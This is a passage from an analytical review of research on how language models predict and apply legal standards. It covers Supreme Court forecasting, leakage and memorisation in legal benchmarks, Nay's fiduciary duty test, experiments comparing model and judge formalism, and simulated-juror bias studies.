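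Researchers with very little money could concentrate on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask a consumer chatbot for advice. Anyone can use these chatbots, so researchers would not need a company's permission to buy a specialist product. They could easily check whether the cases a chatbot cites are real, but judging its advice would be harder, especially in custody disputes, where the legal standard is broad.

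## Predicting how real courts ruled

Courts publish thousands of rulings every year, which researchers use to test models. In legal judgment prediction, they ask a model to predict a ruling from the facts of the case, then check its answer against the court's decision. This tests how models apply legal standards better than most tests do, because a court has to decide who wins even where reasonable lawyers would disagree.

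The word "prediction" is often misleading because most researchers classify rulings that a court has already published, using facts taken from the judgment itself. A lawyer who advises a client on whether to sue has to forecast a ruling that does not exist yet. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain that researchers can rarely get the claim forms, replies and case files that existed before the decision. Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *AnnoCaseLaw*, object that existing datasets often set up the task unrealistically.

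A real forecast uses only the documents a lawyer would have before the ruling. While the Supreme Court case of *Chatrie* was still pending, contributors to the National Law Review gave three commercial legal tools the petition, a brief from each side, part of the record and the transcript of the oral argument. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision below, though one case is little evidence of accuracy.

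### Supreme Court forecasts before language models

In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, Ruger and colleagues (2004) compared a statistical model's predictions for one upcoming term with those of 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The model used six features of each case, such as which lower court it came from, what kind of party was on each side, and whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. It had no information about the specific law or facts in dispute. The model predicted the winner correctly in 75% of cases, while the experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time. A majority vote of the experts in each case was right 66% of the time. Much of the model's lead came from better predictions of how Kennedy and O'Connor would vote. They were moderate justices at the centre of the Court, and the experts found their votes hard to predict.

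In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman built a model that worked even as the Court's justices changed. They tested it on nearly two centuries of decisions, predicting each term from earlier ones. It correctly predicted 72% of justices' votes and 70% of case outcomes.

Those figures should be compared with the accuracy of always picking the petitioner, the party who asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. Petitioners have historically won at least 66% of the time, according to Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* Always picking them might therefore come within a few points of 70%, although Feldman's figure may not cover the same years. The model of Katz, Bommarito and Blackman also used the date of the decision, which nobody knows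 in advance. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, notes that the date can reveal part of the outcome, because a divided Court may take longer to decide.

Other researchers predicted rulings from the text of cases. In 2016, Aletras and colleagues used published judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the Court had found a violation of particular articles of the European Convention. Many later studies used the same design, including large ones on Chinese and Indian courts, and often reported strong results.

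### Forecasts by language models

Stiglitz trained a language model on about fifteen years of Supreme Court cases. The model predicts each justice's vote from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, but no press commentary. He tested it on the term that began in October 2024, which he had kept out of the training set, and compared its predictions with those on FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to predict the Court's votes.

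| Forecaster | Cases covered | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger's statistical model | one term | 67–68% | 75% |
| Ruger's experts, individually | same term | 67–68% | 59% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman | nearly two centuries | 72% | 70% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 term | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players, combined | 2024 term | 80% | 76% |

Stiglitz's model predicted fewer votes correctly than the players did, but more case outcomes. A forecaster who predicts a 5–4 win for a side that wins 9–0, for example, gets four votes wrong but the outcome right. The Court hears only 50 to 60 cases in most terms, so the model's six-point lead amounts to about three cases, and Stiglitz advises some caution about it.

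General-purpose models can do about as well from a prompt alone. Stiglitz cites a study by Haim and colleagues in which such models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of the cases in the 2023 term, slightly below the human players that year. But the Court had issued those rulings by the summer of 2024, so any model with later training data could have been trained on them.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) avoided this problem by testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so their original training data could not include the rulings. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their ability.

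It was also an easy term to predict. Nielson's *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court* reports that FantasySCOTUS players together got 94.74% of the cases right, compared with 76% the year before. A model that got 85% right would have beaten every forecaster in the table but still trailed the players by almost ten points. Accuracy in one term therefore can't be compared directly with accuracy in another.

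Cases from the European Court of Human Rights offer a test closer to applying a standard. Article 10 of the Convention lets a state restrict free expression only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent free-speech cases and asked whether the state had violated Article 10. They used three prompts. In the plainest, they asked only for an assessment and a decision. In another, they included a legal expert's description of the steps the Court follows: it asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate. With the third, the model had to work out the steps from the Court's official guide to Article 10.

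The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would score 77%. GPT-5.4 got 18 cases right with the plain prompt and 17 with each of the other prompts. It did essentially no better than that baseline, even though its input listed the precedents the Court had cited in its reasoning, which could hint at the result.

Three law students also compared the model's reasoning with the Court's. The model's average score for how fully it treated each step was 3.95 out of 5 with the plain prompt and 4.45 with the expert's description. It almost always included all four steps, but Raina and colleagues judge its analysis shallow. They conclude that predictive accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning quality. This conclusion is reasonable, but 22 cases are too few to establish it, because the two prompts differed in accuracy by only one case.

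### Facts written after the decision

A judge writes the statement of facts knowing how the case ends, so a model could infer the winner from which facts the judge included. Researchers call this leakage. In *Clark*, the Michigan Supreme Court reported the time by which the checkout lane would have closed, because its ruling depended on that hour. A court that had ruled for Kmart might instead have written that no witness saw the grapes fall, and both statements could be true.

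Watson and colleagues measured leakage in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as claims of unfair dismissal. A single decision often settles several claims, so they predicted the outcome of each claim separately, as a win, a loss or something else, such as an order to submit more evidence. Their dataset contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions. The input for each claim was a few words naming it and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 tokens. A language model had written the summaries under instructions to leave out the outcome, but human reviewers still found language that revealed the result in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims.

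They scored the models by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. The F1 score for an outcome combines how often the model is right when it predicts that outcome with the share of cases with that outcome that it finds. On a scale of 0 to 100, always answering "loss" would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection.

One of their best models, a simple program that weights 5,000 three-word phrases, scored 62.27. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 on the same summaries. DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, scored 47 with instructions alone and 54 with five worked examples.

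Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek pick out the phrases that might disclose the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it chose 200 of the 5,000. A program that used only these 200 phrases scored 56.07, higher than the PhD students. The students' low score probably has more to do with how little anyone can tell from an 80-token summary than with how well they know employment law.

Removing the 200 phrases lowered the score less than this suggests. When the researchers deleted them from the test claims, the original program's score fell from 62.27 to 60.85. When they deleted the phrases before training a new program, it scored 61.62. Watson and colleagues infer that models use giveaway phrases when available and other useful signals otherwise.

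Both results depend on a rough list of phrases. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30. They agreed with each other on 73% of them, and DeepSeek's labels matched the professor's on only 53%. The researchers give "unauthorised deduction from" as one example of leakage. It could be a finding that an employer docked someone's wages illegally, but it is also the ordinary name for a type of claim, which the parties know from the start. Some of the 200-phrase program's score may therefore come from legitimate information. But deleting phrases leaves the judge's choice of facts in place, so the program trained without the phrases could still benefit from leakage that nobody flagged.

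A cleaner remedy is to use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues report that when Medvedeva and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, performance dropped. Part of the drop may have occurred because early documents can lack facts that the court later learned and relied on.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines a much cruder form of leakage in benchmarks whose answers come from the databases where courts register their decisions. The text of a decision can contain the label that the model is supposed to predict, so the model only has to find it. Masking the label names removes the most obvious clues but not those in the document's structure.

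### Outcomes a model may remember

A model can also predict a ruling correctly because its training data included the ruling or news about it. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues noticed that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones. They switched to cases published from April 2025 onwards, but GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so it could still have included some of them.

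Researchers usually measure the effect by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its training data ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) makes this comparison using general forecasting questions, not questions about courts. GPT-5.4 Mini was 5 percentage points more accurate on questions whose answers were known before the cut-off, and a Claude Sonnet model was 26 points more accurate. Some of the gap could be because the earlier questions were easier.

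*Multi-Legal-Bench* makes a similar comparison for court decisions and finds no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen in training. Only two of the models had training cut-offs before 2025, so the comparison limits how large any advantage could be but doesn't rule one out.

The two results are compatible because forecasting questions tend to concern events that many people write about, while most decisions in a court registry attract no attention. Dahl and colleagues likewise found that models made fewer errors about the most prominent Supreme Court cases. Memory is therefore likely to matter most for Supreme Court and leading human rights cases, and least for ordinary employment claims.

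Testing only on new rulings, as Stillwell and Harrington did, keeps models from recalling the outcomes from their training data. But it leaves few cases to test on, and those rulings are no longer new once companies train their next models. It also doesn't prevent leakage if researchers take the facts from the new judgments.

### Nay's test of fiduciary duty

Most prediction studies mix many areas of law, but *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) tests models on a single open-ended legal standard. The test is part of a wider argument that people could use such standards to tell AI systems what they want.

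A fiduciary has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Company directors are fiduciaries for their shareholders, and investment advisers and lawyers are fiduciaries for their clients. Fiduciary duty is as open-ended a standard as reasonable care. The law cannot list in advance everything an adviser must or must not do with a client's savings, so courts decide afterwards whether the adviser acted with enough loyalty and care.

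Nay collected more than 18,000 opinions from American federal and state courts, issued from 2018 to 2022, that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most. He had text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022, turn each opinion into a series of steps. Each step had a state (the situation), an action (what the alleged fiduciary or a related person did in it) and what Nay calls a legal reward (the court's view of the action, which could be positive, negative or unsure). The model also reviewed its output, and Nay dropped the opinions whose results it did not confidently rate as relevant. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps.

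One opinion concerned M&T Bank's employee retirement plan. One step in it has a negative label. The state is that the plan did not use its bargaining power as a large investor to get the cheapest class of shares, and the action is that the bank left members in costlier mutual funds that "provided identical investment management services".

Nay tested each model by showing it the state and the action and asking for the label. He scored only the steps labelled positive or negative, which were about equally common, so always answering "positive" would get about 50%. He also asked the model for a confidence score out of 100 and calculated accuracy separately for the more confident answers.

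| OpenAI model | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | gave no confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

Nay reads the increase as a sign that models will keep getting better at understanding legal standards as they improve. But the jump from 27% to 73% may have little to do with fiduciary law. The models could answer "unsure", which was never correct on the scored steps, so choosing at random among the three answers would score 33%, which is higher than 27%. Curie also failed to produce a confidence score when asked for one, so it may have scored badly largely because it could not follow the instructions.

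Like the tribunal summaries, these items give away the answer in their wording. In another step from the M&T case, the action described is that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the label is again negative. A model can get this right from the word "failed" without knowing what a fiduciary is. An item that tested the standard would give how often the bank reviewed the funds and what it found, and leave the model to decide whether that was enough.

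Some labels may not record a court's judgment. Three of the six M&T steps begin with what the plaintiffs allege. When an American court refuses to dismiss a case at an early stage, it assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. If the M&T opinion was of this kind, the court had not found that the bank did anything wrong. The model that wrote the labels would have had to distinguish allegations from findings throughout a long opinion.

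That model, text-davinci-003, also got the highest score. Its labelling errors could have raised or lowered that score. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. If the model's test errors are independent of its labelling errors, some of its correct answers will be marked wrong, and a measured accuracy of 78% would correspond to a true accuracy of 85%. But if it repeats all its labelling errors on the test, those wrong answers will be marked correct, and its true accuracy would be 68%. Its five-point lead over text-davinci-002 could come partly from being graded against its own labels.

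Nay argues that the models could not have memorised the answers because the dataset was not on the internet. The finished items were not online, but many court opinions are on free websites, so the models may have been trained on some of the underlying cases.

Nay presented these results as provisional. Paralegals were still checking the items when he released the paper in January 2023, and he planned to publish a larger, corrected set. A convincing replication would need labels that people had checked and descriptions free of words like "failed". Raina and colleagues more recently tested GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, on an open standard, using outcomes taken directly from the Court, and it did no better than the baseline. The two studies differ too much to show that Nay's scores were inflated, but they give little support to the idea that models get steadily better at predicting rulings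 with each generation.

### Learning the judge instead of the law

A forecaster might predict rulings correctly without applying the law, even with no leaked facts and no memory of the outcome. Suppose two Nashville judges hear cases like that of the customer who slipped on olive oil. One lets nearly all of them go to a jury, and the other throws most of them out. A forecaster should first find out which judge has the case, but someone applying the standard of reasonable care should ignore this because it has no bearing on whether the shop should have found the oil.

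In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a model's ability to forecast rulings accurately would count as knowledge of the law. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that people who accept a legal rule use it as a guide to what they should do. A judge also uses the rule this way when she decides a case, and she could hardly reach her decision by forecasting it.

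The best evidence that forecasting rulings differs from applying the law is that some methods forecast well without using any law. Ruger and colleagues' model is one example. *DRAssist* (2025) describes another, by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, which predicts a justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and from how all nine justices voted in earlier cases. It gets 83% of votes right without using any information about the subject of the case. The method could not forecast a pending case, since the Court announces all nine votes together, but it shows how closely votes follow the justices' usual alliances.

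Language models can learn these patterns from text. Stiglitz says his model learned the justices' personalities and preferences, for example that Justice Jackson may be sympathetic to criminal defendants. It also learned that Justice Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor criticises the respondent, the party defending the lower court's decision, during oral argument. This pattern helps predict his vote, but it is not a legal reason to reverse. The model did best on cases decided in June, predicting 90% of them correctly. The Court issues many of its most controversial rulings that month, and Stiglitz thinks the model did well because those cases tend to divide the justices along familiar ideological lines.

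*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gives the model a profile of a justice, drawn from that justice's earlier opinions, and asks it to predict the justice's answer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) instead asks models how they would have voted themselves in 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided between 2006 and 2026. Most models agreed about as often with justices appointed by Democrats as with those appointed by Republicans. This doesn't show that the models were applying the law impartially, because the Court decides many cases unanimously or nearly so, which brings the two rates closer, and the models may have memorized the results of the older cases.

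Relying on the justices' politics also causes errors. Stillwell and Harrington found that much of the models' accuracy on individual votes reflected the Court's usual ideological divisions rather than analysis of the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical legal grounds. Closer analysis of the legal question might have produced better forecasts in those cases.

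## Experiments first run on judges, repeated with models

A model can score as well by predicting rulings from the justices' politics as by working through the law, so its score doesn't show which it did. An experiment can separate the two because researchers control what changes from one case file to the next. Legal scholars had already run such experiments on sitting federal judges, and Eric Posner, a Chicago professor, and Shivam Saran repeated two of them on language models. In both, the leading models followed the stated law more closely than the judges had, though Posner and Saran doubt that this makes the models better judges.

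### Changing one detail at a time

The simpler experiment has a 2 × 2 factorial design. The researchers vary two features of a case, each with two versions, and give every participant one of the four resulting case files at random. The table gives invented results for an appeal in which the features are how the lower court treated precedent and how the defendant is portrayed. Each figure is the share of judges who affirm (let the lower court's decision stand).

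| | Unsympathetic defendant | Sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Lower court followed precedent | 90% | 70% |
| Lower court departed from precedent | 50% | 30% |

The effect of precedent is the difference between the row averages, 80 − 40 = 40 points. The effect of sympathy is the difference between the column averages, 70 − 50 = 20 points. Every judge counts towards both comparisons. The design also shows whether the features interact. Here they don't, because a sympathetic defendant lowers the rate by 20 points in both rows. If sympathy mattered only when the lower court had departed from precedent, there would be no gap in the first row.

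Random assignment spreads strict and lenient judges across the four files, which are identical except for what the researchers changed. If two groups' decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, that change must have caused the difference. An accuracy score doesn't involve this comparison. The experiment also needs no answer key, which is useful where lawyers would disagree about the right result.

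Researchers can give a model the same file many times. A thousand runs can measure precisely how GPT-4o responds to that file, but they all come from one decision-maker, unlike the decisions of 31 judges.

### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran the original experiment on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn wrote the briefs themselves, focusing on one easily understood legal issue. They varied whether the precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant had sympathetic or unsympathetic characteristics, which had no legal bearing on the appeal.

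The judges' affirmance rates for the two defendants were 45 percentage points apart, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet in their written reasons, the judges focused on the precedent, other legal points and policy, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

These estimates are rough because, with about 15 judges on each side of a comparison, chance can shift the gap by about 30 points. Sympathy may have mattered much less than the 45-point gap suggests, and a moderate effect of precedent could have gone unnoticed. A larger study, *Judges in the Lab*, makes it less likely that such an effect was missed. It gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, with a precedent that went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him. Even with about 100 judges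 for each version, the effect of precedent was barely detectable.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o and got the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applies the stated law without regard to sympathy or consequences.

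Some published figures are unreliable. *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time, and that students followed precedent 85% of the time and GPT-4o over 90%. But the experiment could not measure how often judges were swayed, because each judge saw only one defendant. The 45-point gap between the defendants implies that at least 45% of the judges would have decided differently with the other defendant, but the design cannot give a more exact figure.

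In the January 2025 version of *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran wrote that the model followed the law "more accurately than the judges did". This overstates the result, because Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak. A weak precedent is a reason for a result but does not settle it, so a judge who gives it little weight has not necessarily made a legal error. A model whose decisions change sharply with a weak precedent may be giving it too much weight. The experiment shows that GPT-4o responds to precedent, but not that it gives precedent the right weight.

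### Prompting the model to weigh sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. By Mousicos's account, they introduced it to legal realism, the theory that judges respond to social and emotional factors as well as to law, and urged it to think about justice more broadly. They also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The paper's abstract reported "little success" with these prompts in January 2025 and was revised that October to report none.

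In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran published a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited. The summary infers that the formalism is "deeply embedded" in the architecture of the model they tested. A larger set of experiments that included the same model gives reason to doubt this. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases in which the legal rule pointed one way and justice the other.

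The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. So they could respond to considerations outside the law, but unlike the people in the study, they did not weigh these against the law. Asking the models to be sympathetic, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but still far more rigid than people.

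Posner has suggested a cause that lies more in training data than in architecture. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to what actually moved the judge. Spamann and Klöhn's results fit this well. If judges respond to a defendant's character but leave it out of their reasons, a model trained on those reasons is unlikely to learn that it mattered. But nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, for example by training a model on the decisions without the opinions.

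A conflict between law and justice also differs from the ordinary use of a standard. The law itself requires some weighing when the standard is "reasonable care", so even a strict formalist has to decide how much thirty-five minutes of spilled oil matters. The second experiment is closer to ordinary use because half of the judges had to apply a standard.

### Which state's law governs a car accident

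In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges an invented case about a car accident connected to both Kansas and Nebraska. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. The choice mattered because only one state capped the damages the injured person could recover.

Each judge was told to sit in one of two other states, Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming follows the traditional doctrine, *lex loci delicti*, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. This is a rule, because the location alone determines which law applies. South Dakota uses a standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, based on factors such as where the injury happened and where the parties live. When both parties live in the same state and the question is how much one owes the other, this test usually selects the law of their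 home state.

Klerman and Spamann could therefore make the two doctrines give opposite answers on the same facts.

| Accident happened in | Both parties live in | Answer under the rule | Expected answer under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the cap | State without it | Cap | Full damages |
| State without the cap | State with it | Full damages | Cap |

They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. Three features with two versions each made eight case files (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). Each file went to seven or eight judges, who had 50 minutes.

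Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered. The law called for the cap in half of the files, so a group of judges who ignored the law would still match it about half the time. These judges did not do clearly better than that.

Judges can be right half the time in several ways. A judge who always applies the law of the place of the accident will be right in every Wyoming file and wrong in every South Dakota file. A judge who always awards full damages will be right in half of the files for each state. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both habits. In a summary that Lutzi posted in 2023, they report that judges assigned the standard tended to decide as if the older rule applied, and that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both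 doctrines. In a 2021 draft, they had reported the unexpected result that many judges gave full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in any version of the case, under either doctrine. Some other models sometimes departed from the law, as the judges had. Posner and Saran interpret these results as a trend towards complete formalism as models improve.

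The perfect score depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran use Klerman and Spamann's definition, which counts any departure from the law. They concede that this definition fits standards badly, because a judge who departs from the surface reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. In personal injury cases, the Second Restatement, the influential summary of American law from which the test comes, applies the law of the place of injury unless another state has a more significant relationship. A South Dakota judge who applied the law of the place of the accident would therefore have had an argument, while a Wyoming judge who did not apply it is harder to defend.

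GPT-5 followed the standard exactly as reliably as the rule. The judges followed the rule somewhat more often than the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that GPT-5 treated the standard as another rule, under which the law of the shared home state applies. That works when the case has one widely accepted answer. But this result does not show what GPT-5 would do with the Nashville spill, where the facts could support either outcome and no such shortcut exists.

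### Mistakes or sound judgment

The dispute over these results has some practical urgency. Posner noted in his lecture that, according to surveys, most federal judges now use AI tools in some way, and that the American Arbitration Association has built an AI system for deciding disputes. A formalist model could correct judges' departures from the law if those departures are mistakes, but it would remove something valuable if they are part of good judging.

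Posner and Saran take the second view. They argue that judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. According to their summary, applying rules strictly might be useful where emotion could cloud a judge's decision, but they added by hand that they doubt there are many such cases.

They also argue that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal almost as the students did, and few people would call students better judges than professionals. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in his lecture. They conclude that the model, too, is a worse judge than the professionals.

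This argument is weaker than it looks because the experiment measured only how students responded to one precedent and one defendant. Students may be worse judges because they know less law, misread evidence or run a courtroom badly, but the experiment tested none of those things. To count the model's resemblance to students against it, Posner and Saran would first have to show that the judges' response to this defendant was better, which is the point in dispute.

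*I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), a response to *Judge AI*, presents a sitting judge's different account of the job. In it, law professor Nancy Rapoport interviews Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a bankruptcy court in Missouri. Norton has limited power to "do equity", but where the law and evidence compel a result that would set a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it." She can still respond to an unjust result without pretending that the law allows another. She may add a footnote explaining that a higher court binds her and urging that court to reconsider, and she may have warned the lawyers beforehand that they should settle.

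Norton describes her own practice, and Spamann and Klöhn's judges also wrote reasons that made their decisions look more bound by law than they were. Their failure to disclose these departures from the law is the best argument against reading them as wisdom. If a judge thinks mercy should affect the outcome, she can write that, and an appeals court can then decide whether it should, but nobody can review a reason she leaves out, perhaps because she is unaware of it.

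It is also hard for judges to act on sympathy without favouring people like themselves. Rachlinski and Wistrich reviewed experiments and field studies on judges and concluded that judges are, on the whole, excellent decision-makers. But they also report that judges rule more favourably for litigants they find sympathetic and for those who share their demographic characteristics. Few people would defend the second tendency, and a judge may not be able to tell it from the first. Some outside influences have nothing to do with justice. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research on asylum cases in which approving one application made approval of the next less likely.

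These findings don't make a formalist model the right replacement for a judge. The law sometimes requires judges to consider a person's character, most obviously in sentencing, and a model that dismissed it there would make a legal mistake. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) objects more broadly that a system can state the law and weigh the evidence in a judge's voice without doing what makes judging legitimate.

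The claim that models are more consistent than people is more modest and better supported. Katz and Zamir found much less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) measured how far sentences from models and from judges were from the judges' average, and every model deviated less than the judges did. The study infers that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. But this benchmark favours any system that gives typical answers. If five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, they are on average 2.4 years from their mean of 6. A model that answered "5 years" every time would be one year away. It would also repeat any leniency or harshness that all the judges shared.

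### How far two case files can reach

Posner and Saran's evidence comes from one war crimes appeal and one car accident case. Sympathy had a large effect on the judges in the appeal, but Klerman and Spamann detected no effect in the accident case. Their sample was twice as big, so they would very probably have detected an effect of 45 points. Sympathy may matter more when someone's liberty is at stake, or the two portraits in the accident case may have been too mild. Either way, the claim that judges follow their sympathies and models follow the law rests mainly on the war crimes appeal.

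The judges also had less time and help than usual. Fifty minutes is short for an appeal, though long for a laboratory experiment. Norton describes reading the briefs, doing her own research and discussing the issues with her law clerks before she decides. Clerks often work out which state's law applies, so the accident case may have tested judges on something they rarely do alone. A model doesn't have this handicap because it processes the whole file every time. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the judges' working conditions, and it would be fairer to compare the model with a judge and her clerks.

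The decisions had no consequences either, since no defendant went to prison and no higher court could reverse the judge. This could have shifted the results in either direction. In real cases, fear of reversal might make judges follow precedent more closely, but seeing a person in the courtroom might sway them more than reading about one.

Both judge experiments were public before the models came out, so the models' training data may include them. This contamination cannot easily explain the main result in the war crimes case. If GPT-4o had memorized the outcome of the real appeal, it would have tended to give the same decision in all four files, but its decisions changed with the precedent. It could still have learned from the 2016 paper that the defendant's characteristics were legally irrelevant, which would make it less likely to respond to them. The risk is greater in the accident case,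 because a published discussion of the experiment can reveal the expected answer for each version. Researchers could check for contamination by writing a new case about different states and a different conflict between their laws.

Formalism in one task also does not carry over to every model or every legal question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions in which five models advised whether to break a contract. In each, one party had a more profitable offer and could fully compensate the other for the breach. When not told to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Economists who favour such breaches consider them efficient, while others think that a promise should be kept. Both models were consistent, but their advice reflected opposite views of what a contract is for, so the advice a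 client received would depend on which model he used.

### Irrelevant facts that do move models

Models seem less formalist when researchers ask them to act as jurors. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* tested models on sexual assault cases that varied the defendant's race, the number of allegations and the delay before the accuser reported the crime. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* tested models including GPT-4o, whose decisions in the war crimes appeal were not affected by sympathy.

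The models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for human jurors, and the models' answers varied less. Like the human jurors, the models were biased against White defendants, which the researchers attribute partly to stereotypes about which race commits which crime. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported sooner, while the timing hardly affected the human jurors. Unlike the defendant's race, a delay in reporting could be relevant, because memories fade.

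The newest experiment of this kind, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), had models play jurors with different profiles in controversial criminal cases. It varied the defendant's background and added emotional statements from the defendant. The simulated jurors tended to keep their early impressions, and their decisions often followed their ideology or their affinity with the defendant. Emotional statements could help or hurt the defendant.

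Part of this result comes from the set-up. If a prompt tells a model to act as a juror with strong political views, a decision along political lines may only show that the model followed the prompt. The study also replaced testimony and cross-examination with the defendant's speech and left out deliberation, in which other jurors might have corrected some of the bias. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* is therefore better evidence that a fact such as race can bias a model, although it used older models.

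The two sets of results may differ because the models were given different questions as well as different roles. Posner and Saran's models decided a point of law on undisputed facts. A juror has to decide whom to believe and what probably happened, and the law gives little guidance on either. The Nashville spill raises questions of both law and fact. A model could state the notice requirement correctly and still find the customer's account of the accident more believable because of who she is.

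## Comparing models with ordinary people on what is reasonable

American juries decide whether a defendant was careful enough when reasonable people could disagree about it. Delaware's standard instruction describes negligence as lacking the care "a reasonably prudent and careful person would exercise in similar circumstances". Jurors usually get no further guidance, and the judge may not be allowed to answer their questions about the standard. Jaeger (2021) points out in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* that the people who apply the standard therefore largely define it. This makes it natural to judge a model's answers about what is reasonable against the views of people without legal training.

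### Whether the reasonable person describes or prescribes

Comparing models with ordinary people works best if "the reasonable person" describes how people actually behave. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which many scholars treat as the origin of the standard, a man's badly built haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had done his best. The English court held him to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence", whatever his own abilities. Later judges spoke of "the man in the Clapham omnibus", an ordinary Londoner on a bus.

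A purely descriptive standard would excuse any carelessness that is common enough. If a quarter of grocery stores would have found the spilled olive oil in Nashville within thirty-five minutes, and "reasonable" means average, the store was not negligent, because most stores would have missed the oil too. It was negligent under what Jaeger calls an aspirational standard, which compares the defendant with the most careful members of the community. He puts the cut-off at about the 90th percentile, and admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary.

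Other accounts derive the standard from a principle. The best known is Learned Hand's economic formula, which requires a precaution if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the harm the accident would cause. Under this formula, a shop could be negligent even if no shop in the country would have found the oil. Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, has likewise written that evidence from real passengers on the Clapham omnibus would be irrelevant. On a prescriptive account, a survey can help predict what a jury will decide but can't establish that the decision is right.

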